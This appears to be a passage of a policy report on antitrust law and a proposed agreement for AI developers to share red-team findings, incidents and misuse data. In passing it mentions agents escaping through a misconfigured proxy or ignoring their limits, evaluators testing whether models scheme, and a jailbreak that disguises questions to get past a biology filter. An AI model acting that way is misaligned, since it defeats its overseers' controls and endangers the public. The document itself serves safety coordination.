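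Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that the senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year. Neither attempt seems to have produced a law by early December.

### Arguments over an exemption

Schnabel and Crane, who wrote the Just Security article and developed an earlier version of the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, make the fullest case for the bill. They accept that the 2015 cyber exemption may have changed little about what the law allowed, but they think it helped by making the law clear enough for companies to act. They would welcome guidance from the agencies but point out that it would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law.

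They also want to protect some joint delays, such as an agreement to offer new models only to trusted customers at first, which would slow distillation. Developers may also want to give the government longer than 30 days to test their models, but each may fear losing customers by waiting alone. Without a statute, an agreement to wait could look like an illegal restriction on output.

Felstead also supports legislation, either a new exemption or an addition to existing laws, but he opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI developers. For pauses, he thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach specified dangerous capabilities. Companies that obey such a law would not be conspiring with each other.

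Google endorsed the bill, Anthropic's chief executive called for a narrow waiver, and OpenAI said it could begin safety work without one. Sunny Gandhi, co-director of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said that if companies could coordinate without legal risk, they would "lose the excuse for staying silent". That argument applies even if companies exaggerate their legal fears.

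Most of the antitrust specialists on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel preferred guidance to an exemption. One wanted the agencies to reply promptly to companies that ask about a particular plan, but warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another argued that agencies can correct outdated guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law, an important advantage in such a fast-changing field. At least one respondent was open to either guidance or an exemption for explicit coordination.

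Guidance would probably be enough for most incident sharing, because the specialists already expect courts to allow it. The guidance could explain how the agencies would treat each of the three examples above. A cautious company could still worry about private lawsuits, but it could show a judge that it had followed the agencies' advice. The case for a statute is stronger for joint delays, which current law is much less likely to permit.

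Other officials and critics oppose an exemption more firmly. Ferguson, speaking for himself and not for the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both an antitrust exemption and new regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption let established companies work together. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption, Huamani reported.

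In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout objects that the companies are asking for immunity from collusion law together with their own regulator and limits on state laws. Hanley and Rao also oppose an exemption.

These objections are much stronger against joint delays than against warnings about attacks, and the 2026 bill is open to them because it protects both. Congress could pass the information-sharing part first and debate joint delays separately.

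### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

Subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, not over an exchange of incident reports. They filed in federal court in Northern California and want to represent paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. They claim that slower development would make their subscriptions less valuable.

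Huamani reports that the complaint focuses on 12 September, when the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. The complaint also cites a July statement, signed by senior employees at several developers, that competitive pressure made it hard for any company to slow down alone. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

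The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the companies agreed with one another. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that a complaint must include facts that suggest an agreement, not just describe competitors behaving alike and assert that they conspired. Public expressions of support are weaker evidence than a signed commitment with dates, inspections and penalties. But a slowdown would probably need such terms to work, and Felstead points out that they would also help prove an illegal agreement.

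Companies can exchange incident reports without promising to slow down. If company A reports that an agent escaped through a misconfigured network proxy, company B can check its own proxy and still release its next model on schedule. If B finds the same fault, it may decide by itself to delay the model. The legal risk would increase if A and B discussed how long both should wait.

The lawsuit could still affect companies that only share incidents. If it reaches discovery, the plaintiffs will probably ask for messages between the developers about safety. An email in which an engineer describes an attack and then asks "are you still planning to launch in June?" would be useful to them, even if the engineer was only being friendly. Companies should keep incident reports separate from policy discussions about slowing down, and have different people handle each where they can.

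### Whether contracts are too slow

Schnabel and Crane argue in Just Security that formal contracts often will not help, because AI research moves too fast. They are right about contracts that companies negotiate after someone finds a problem, since negotiation can take weeks.

A master agreement avoids most of this delay because the companies sign it beforehand. Drafting it may take a year, as it did for the Forum, but an engineer can then send a report within minutes if it fits the agreed categories. The contract can also give lawyers a short checklist so they only need to review unusual cases.

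A signed contract may also bring protection that an informal call would not. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason, not the per se rule, to companies "making or performing a contract" for a qualifying research venture. Schnabel and Crane think the Act will generally be unavailable to AI developers because it depends on formal arrangements. A standing agreement would supply the contract they think is missing.

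The companies could also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing. A plaintiff who later won a case over conduct covered by the notice would recover only their actual loss, so the $30 million award in the earlier example would fall to $10 million, plus interest and legal costs. The notice must identify the companies and describe the venture's purpose, but it doesn't have to include any attacks.

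The law's definition of a joint venture includes testing and the exchange of research information, so joint red-teaming would probably qualify. Sharing a list of banned users might not, because it is harder to describe as research. The law excludes most exchanges of information about prices and sales. It also excludes agreements that restrict how companies market or distribute their products, so it would offer little protection if companies agreed to delay a release.

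The Forum's experience shows the limits of this answer to Schnabel and Crane. Its members had already signed their agreement when Meserole told Congress that antitrust concerns were still making them cautious about distillation. Signing in advance removed the need to negotiate each exchange, but it did not make lawyers confident about every subject. A master agreement works best for routine warnings that are clearly lawful, while guidance or a statute would help more with new and disputed kinds of cooperation.

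### What contract terms can prove to a court

A contract is evidence of what the companies intended to do. The Supreme Court said in 1918 that good intentions don't excuse a harmful restraint, but that knowing its purpose can help a court understand its likely effects. Terms that limit reports to safety problems, ban discussion of prices and release dates, and leave each company free to make its own decisions would support the companies' account of their purpose.

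Records of what the companies shared would be stronger evidence. If company A can produce every report it sent and show that only safety staff at company B opened them, a plaintiff will have difficulty arguing that the exchange was a cover for collusion. If the records show regular questions about launch dates, the contract's ban on such questions will help the plaintiff show that the companies knew they were improper.

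The same evidence would help companies use the 2026 bill if it became law. A permitted-use clause would support their claim that security was their only purpose, and access records could show that their internal controls worked. But copying the bill's wording into a contract would not be enough, because the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith.

The contract also proves that the companies made an agreement, which plaintiffs usually struggle to establish. This does little harm if the companies agreed only to exchange warnings. It would be very damaging if the contract required every member to stop releasing models whenever one of them reported a dangerous result, because a court could treat that term as an agreement to restrict output even if it didn't use the word "delay".

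A contract cannot give the companies immunity from antitrust law. They can promise not to sue each other, but they can't make that promise on behalf of their customers, a state attorney general or the European Commission. A clause declaring that the exchange complies with antitrust law would not bind a judge. Only legislation can create an exemption, and the companies would still have to meet its conditions.

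## A model agreement for AI developers, clause by clause

The agreement described here combines provisions from contracts and laws in other industries with terms that AI developers have made public. No AI developer has signed or proposed it. It uses no wording from the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which is unpublished.

Like ISDA's documents, the model agreement has a fixed master text, a one-page letter in which each company makes a few choices, and a short form for each report.

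| Clause | Main obstacle it lowers | Closest existing text |
|---|---|---|
| Joining by letter | Negotiation | ISDA's protocols |
| Covered information | Negotiation | The Forum's categories and SAFE's list of events |
| Sensitivity labels | Loss of trade secrets | Traffic Light Protocol |
| Permitted use | Loss of trade secrets, antitrust | The Forum's nine permitted uses |
| Excluded subjects | Antitrust | The power companies' 2000 exchange plan |
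| No admission, no warranty | Liability | Biological materials agreement |
| Compelled disclosure | Liability | Microsoft's data agreement |
| Personal data | Privacy law | Lantern |
| Redaction and publication | Loss of trade secrets | Evaluators' 2026 agreements |
| Deadlines | Delay | SAFE |
| Neutral administrator | Distrust between rivals | MITRE's role in aviation |
| Breach, exit and amendment | Distrust, outdated terms | Lantern, airline memoranda and ISDA's protocols |

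### Joining and scope

A company signs one letter to the administrator, and its signature binds it to every other member. The letter has three boxes for the kinds of information a company will exchange: red-team findings, incidents and near misses, and misuse data. Members exchange each kind only with others that ticked the same box. A fourth box commits the company to deadlines for sending reports. The letter has no space for custom terms, because negotiating them would cause delays, as it does with ISDA's schedules.

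Covered information includes the Frontier Model Forum's three categories, plus the incidents and near misses they don't clearly cover. Near misses include any case in which an agent gained unauthorised internet access or took control of a shared system. Some companies would find this too broad. The Forum warns that a vague mandate can send members too many low-value reports, and that important warnings can be missed when nobody is responsible for receiving them. To reduce these risks, the agreement lists specific events and requires each member to name a safety team that is always on call.

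### Labels and permitted use

The sender puts a Traffic Light Protocol label on each report to control who may see it. A working attack is labeled red by default, so only named people can read it. Recipients may use it only for the Forum's nine safety purposes.

Recipients must also store reports where product and sales staff can't open them, which would help recipients meet the internal-controls condition in the U.S. Senate bill. Anyone who reads about a rival's unreleased model must stay out of launch planning until that model is public. A startup where the same five engineers read reports and plan launches could instead name two readers and keep a record of what they open, though this gives the sender less protection.

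Many technology companies' contracts include a "residuals" clause, which lets staff use whatever they remember of the other party's confidential information without notes. Few developers would share a description of their filters on those terms, so the model agreement lets the recipient's staff use what they remember only for safety work.

Members also give one another permission to check whether an attack works on their public models. The tester uses a registered account, sends no more than 200 requests for each finding, deletes the answers within 30 days, and does not train on them. Without this permission, a developer that tested a rival's model could break terms of service like those Anthropic enforced against OpenAI in 2025.

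### Information about weapons

Labels mainly protect the sender, but some information could endanger the public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. A transcript in which a model explains how to grow a pathogen is hazardous even if it reveals nothing about the company's technology.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each company independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak is about 6 per cent with six companies and 70 per cent with 120.

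Members may share an attack but not the dangerous answer it produces. The sender demonstrates the attack with a harmless question, such as one about an invented organism. This won't always work, because a filter trained on real pathogens may ignore an invented one. In that case, the recipient's own biologists can try the attack with real questions. Even describing the answer needs care, since saying which step the model got right may reveal which step is difficult.

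US export controls also limit what developers can share. They cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use listed items, and the list includes certain pathogens and toxins. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, with an exception for permanent residents and some refugees. An email between two offices in San Francisco could therefore need a licence if a recipient is a foreign national. Companies can't solve this by excluding all foreign staff, because US law also limits discrimination by citizenship.

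Published information generally falls outside these rules. The controls on hacking tools also have an exception for technical information sent to people responsible for fixing a vulnerability. That exception should help with a weakness in a developer's servers, but it's unclear whether it covers a jailbreak. The rules on pathogens have no equally clear exception. Those on nuclear weapons are stricter. The Atomic Energy Act restricts design information no matter who produces it, and this might include information produced by an AI model.

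Members therefore can't use the exchange to send dangerous answers. A developer that needs an expert opinion on one has to ask a government body that can lawfully receive it. The drawback is that rivals may learn that a model is dangerous without learning exactly how.

### Commercial subjects and the lawyer's role

Reports and meetings may not cover prices, costs, customers, release dates, purchases of computing power or scores for unreleased models. Training methods are harder to exclude because they may have caused the incident. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what may be too commercially sensitive to publish. But if rewarding an agent for finishing tasks quickly led it to ignore its limits, other developers need to know. The sender may describe such a cause in general terms once a lawyer has read the description.

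Lawyers don't read every report. The engineer first answers six questions about whether it contains or concerns:

- an excluded commercial subject
- an unreleased model
- personal data
- a customer's confidential information
- information about weapons
- an event that the company may have to report to a government.

If every answer is no, the engineer can send the report. If any answer is yes, a lawyer has eight hours to approve that part, edit it or refuse it in writing. The company's board receives a list of refusals every three months, so directors can see if the lawyers are blocking too much.

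Some lawyers will object that engineers may answer the questions wrongly. The lawyers can reduce mistakes by training the engineers and checking a sample of reports afterwards. Reviewing every report would be safer for the company, but it would bring back much of the delay the agreement is supposed to remove.

### Liability, official demands and personal data

Members agree that a report is not an admission of fault and that receiving one creates no duty to another member. The sender gives no warranty that the report is complete or that a suggested fix will work. Without this term, company A might not share a useful filter setting in case it broke company B's product. The protection doesn't cover deliberate falsehoods, because a member could otherwise lie to make rivals look for weaknesses that don't exist. Members would probably disagree about whether it should cover gross carelessness.

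If a court or regulator orders a recipient to disclose a report, the recipient must warn the sender where the law allows, disclose only what the order requires, and ask for confidential treatment.

Some official requests are not orders, such as one in November 2026, when a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic why an evaluator's report on AI research at the company contained redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not provide the missing information because it was commercially sensitive. Under this agreement, a company that receives such a request for a rival's report must pass the request to the rival instead of answering it. This rule can't stop employees from reporting suspected crimes. US trade-secret law protects people who confidentially give a secret to the government or a lawyer for that purpose.

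A separate annex covers misuse data. By default, members send account details but not conversations. Account details may not show what the user was trying to do, so a member may add a short extract from the conversation if its lawyer agrees. The recipient must investigate before it punishes a user, as in Lantern. If a record proves wrong, the sender must notify everyone who opened it.

### What evaluators may publish

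AI developers' agreements with outside evaluators show how much control developers want over sensitive findings. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation, according to METR (2026).

Anthropic had similar power over a review of its August risk report. It could veto publication or redact any part, although it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

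Anthropic's terms have since become less strict. It gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and can't veto the conclusions they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). It can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the removed information.

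In November, OpenAI agreed to pilots with four evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common procedures, under which the company can ask for redactions and a delay before publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of one agreement. That agreement bars Transluce, a non-profit research lab, from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

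Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, has a four-month pilot with OpenAI. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the pilot.

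These pilots are narrower than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The model agreement adopts Apollo's rule on redactions. A sender may remove trade secrets, personal data and dangerous details, but not facts that are merely embarrassing. The sender must mark each redaction and give a reason for it. Recipients may tell other members if a redaction prevented them from testing a fix. Unlike Transluce's public findings, reports may cover internal models, because the July break-in at Hugging Face involved a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

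Developers will probably want to redact more from reports they send to rivals than from reports evaluators write. White wrote that the information Anthropic removed from METR's report could accelerate other AI developers. METR could see that information because it doesn't build competing models, but all the developers in a sharing agreement do.

Members may publish a working attack once all the affected companies have fixed it, or after 45 days if that comes first. The administrator can extend the limit once, to 90 days. Both periods have precedents in software security, where the CERT Coordination Center normally waits 45 days and Google's Project Zero normally gives companies 90 days to issue a fix. Developers of open models may object to any fixed date, because they can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

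### Deadlines and the administrator

A company that ticked the deadline box must send a red-team finding within 24 hours of confirming that it works on another member's model. It must report an incident or a near miss within four business days, the period SAFE proposed. For a near miss, the four days start when staff discover the event, even if they don't yet know the cause. Members may correct an early report without penalty.

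Every recipient has to acknowledge a red-team finding within 4 hours and say within 72 hours whether it has a fix. The sending deadlines are optional because companies with many incidents might otherwise refuse to sign. Members can see which companies have accepted the sending deadlines, which puts some pressure on the rest to accept them too.

A neutral administrator keeps the list of members, delivers reports and records who opens them. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. An administrator should meet the same standard, but it still needs funding. Charging members equal fees, fixed three years ahead, would prevent one large member from threatening to withdraw its money.

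Thieves would want a collection of working attacks. METR, which handles developers' confidential information, had two near misses in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and tried in May to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

The model agreement requires senders to encrypt attacks so that only the recipients can read them. The administrator can see who sent a report and who opened it, but not the attack itself. It therefore can't check reports for forbidden commercial subjects, so each company has to do this check.

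### Proving a breach

A recipient could break the agreement by leaking an attack or by using it for a forbidden purpose. Leaks are easier to trace, because the sender can give each recipient a slightly different copy and register a digital fingerprint of each version with the administrator. If three sentences each have two interchangeable wordings, there are 2³ = 8 versions, enough for a group of six. Seven sentences give 128, enough for a group of 120. If a copy appears online, its wording shows which company received that version.

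Matching the wording isn't conclusive proof of who leaked the document, because the sender has every version and could have leaked one itself. Someone with two copies could also mix them. Some attacks stop working if anyone changes a word, so the sender has to put the differences in the surrounding explanation, which a leaker could delete.

Forbidden use happens inside the recipient's company, where the sender can't see it. Suppose B uses A's report to copy A's filter and sells the result. A would see only a similar product, which B could have developed by itself. The administrator can tell from its records that B's staff opened the report, but not how they used it.

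If A can show that B opened the report and later released something very similar, B must produce its development records. An independent expert examines both companies' files and tells each company only whether B broke the agreement and why. Recipients may dislike this rule, since a false accusation could expose their engineering work to an outsider. A 12-month time limit and a requirement that A pay for the expert if it loses would discourage weak claims.

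Damages alone may not deter misuse. If a company gains *G* by cheating, other members have a probability *p* of proving it, and the penalty is *S*, a company that cares only about money will obey when

*pS* > *G*.

If cheating is worth $2 million and the chance of proving it is 5 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $40 million to deter it. If better records raise that chance to 25 per cent, the threshold falls to $8 million. Courts in the United States and England may refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of proportion to the harm or to the interest it protects, so good records are more useful than a large figure in the contract.

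A company that wins a trade-secret lawsuit can get compensation and a court order to stop the other side from using the information. For wilful misuse, US federal law also allows extra damages of up to twice the compensation. But trade-secret law lets others develop the same information independently, and a jailbreak may not qualify as a trade secret, so the contract has to protect attacks separately. Disputes go to confidential arbitration so that nobody has to describe an unfixed attack in public court papers.

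The administrator can also suspend a member. Suspension could hurt a company more than a fine, but it could also leave that company's users exposed. A suspended member therefore loses access to the general collection but still gets urgent warnings about its own models.

Excluding a competitor can also create an antitrust risk. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member was not automatically illegal, but the Court was more suspicious of expulsions by groups that control something competitors need. The model agreement reduces this risk by having the administrator decide whether to exclude a member, under written rules and after a hearing.

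### Leaving and changing the agreement

A company may leave with 30 days' notice, but it must keep protecting the information it has already received. The administrator tells the other members about the departure, because they need to know where their information is, but does not announce it publicly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a similar "silent exit option" that METR offered participants in a pilot with several developers. Keeping departures private makes it easier for companies to join, but it also protects a company that leaves to avoid reporting an embarrassing incident.

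METR acknowledges that it was more selective about which redactions to challenge because it wanted to keep good relationships with companies. An administrator could become similarly reluctant to discipline members, which is another reason to fix its fees in advance.

The administrator proposes amendments once a year. If two-thirds of members approve a change, it binds every member from a set date, unlike an ISDA protocol, which binds only the parties that adopt it. Members that object may leave. This keeps all members on the same text, but some companies may refuse to sign a contract that others can change. If a law that protects sharing expires, members keep sharing unless they give notice that they are pausing it for the affected category.

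### One finding, hour by hour

Suppose companies A, B and C have all signed the agreement and ticked every box. A tester at company A finds a way to disguise questions so that they get past the biology filter on the company's model.

| Time | What happens | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The tester finds the attack | |
| Hour 2 | A harmless version also works on B's and C's public models | The testing permission |
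| Hour 3 | The tester completes the form, and marks one transcript because it contains real instructions for growing a pathogen | The six questions |
| Hour 4 | A sends the attack to B and C without the transcript | The rules on scope, labels and use |
| Hour 7 | B and C acknowledge it | The 4-hour deadline |
| Hour 10 | A's lawyer confirms that the transcript must stay inside the company | The lawyer, applying the weapons rule |
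| Hour 16 | B blocks the attack | B's own decision |
| Hour 30 | C searches its logs and finds that a user has already used the attack | C's lawyer |
| Hour 36 | An engineer at C asks when A's next model is due, and A refuses to answer | The list of excluded subjects |
| Hour 76 | B has reported a fix, and C says it is still working on one | The 72-hour deadline |
| Day 45 | C now has a fix too, and A publishes a description of the attack | The publication rule |

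B and C learn about the attack while A's lawyer is still reviewing the transcript, because the companies agreed on confidentiality and permitted use when they joined.

C's discovery at hour 30 raises legal questions that the agreement can't settle in advance. C's lawyer has to decide whether the user's activity triggers a duty to report. The California and New York laws generally require a report only after actual harm, so C may have no duty under them yet. US privacy law lets C give the conversation to the authorities in an emergency, such as when the user seems close to hurting someone. The lawyer also has to check C's privacy policy before C sends the user's email address to A and B.

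### When a recipient is sued

Now suppose C took 20 days to block the attack. On day 12, another user got instructions from C's model for making a toxin and poisoned a colleague, who survived and sued C for negligence.

The colleague's lawyers can demand A's report in discovery. C warns A, and A asks the court for a protective order. The court may stop the lawyers from publishing the attack, but it will probably let them read the report. The report shows that C knew about the weakness 12 days before the poisoning. C can't use the agreement's no-duty clause against the colleague, because the colleague never signed it.

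B's records could also hurt C because they show that B blocked the same attack within 12 hours of receiving it, which suggests that C could have acted sooner. C can answer that its model works differently and that a hasty fix would have blocked legitimate medical questions. C's engineering notes will matter more than anything in the agreement.

A is in a better position because the user got the instructions from C's model and A had warned C within hours. But A may still have to produce documents and send an engineer to testify. If A's own model also remained vulnerable for weeks, A's report could become evidence in another case.

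The companies could reduce these risks by deleting their records every month, though they would have to stop once they expected a lawsuit. Without the records, however, A would have trouble proving that B had misused a report, and all three companies would lose their best defence against a claim of collusion. The model agreement keeps delivery records for five years but requires recipients to delete the attacks once they no longer need them for testing.
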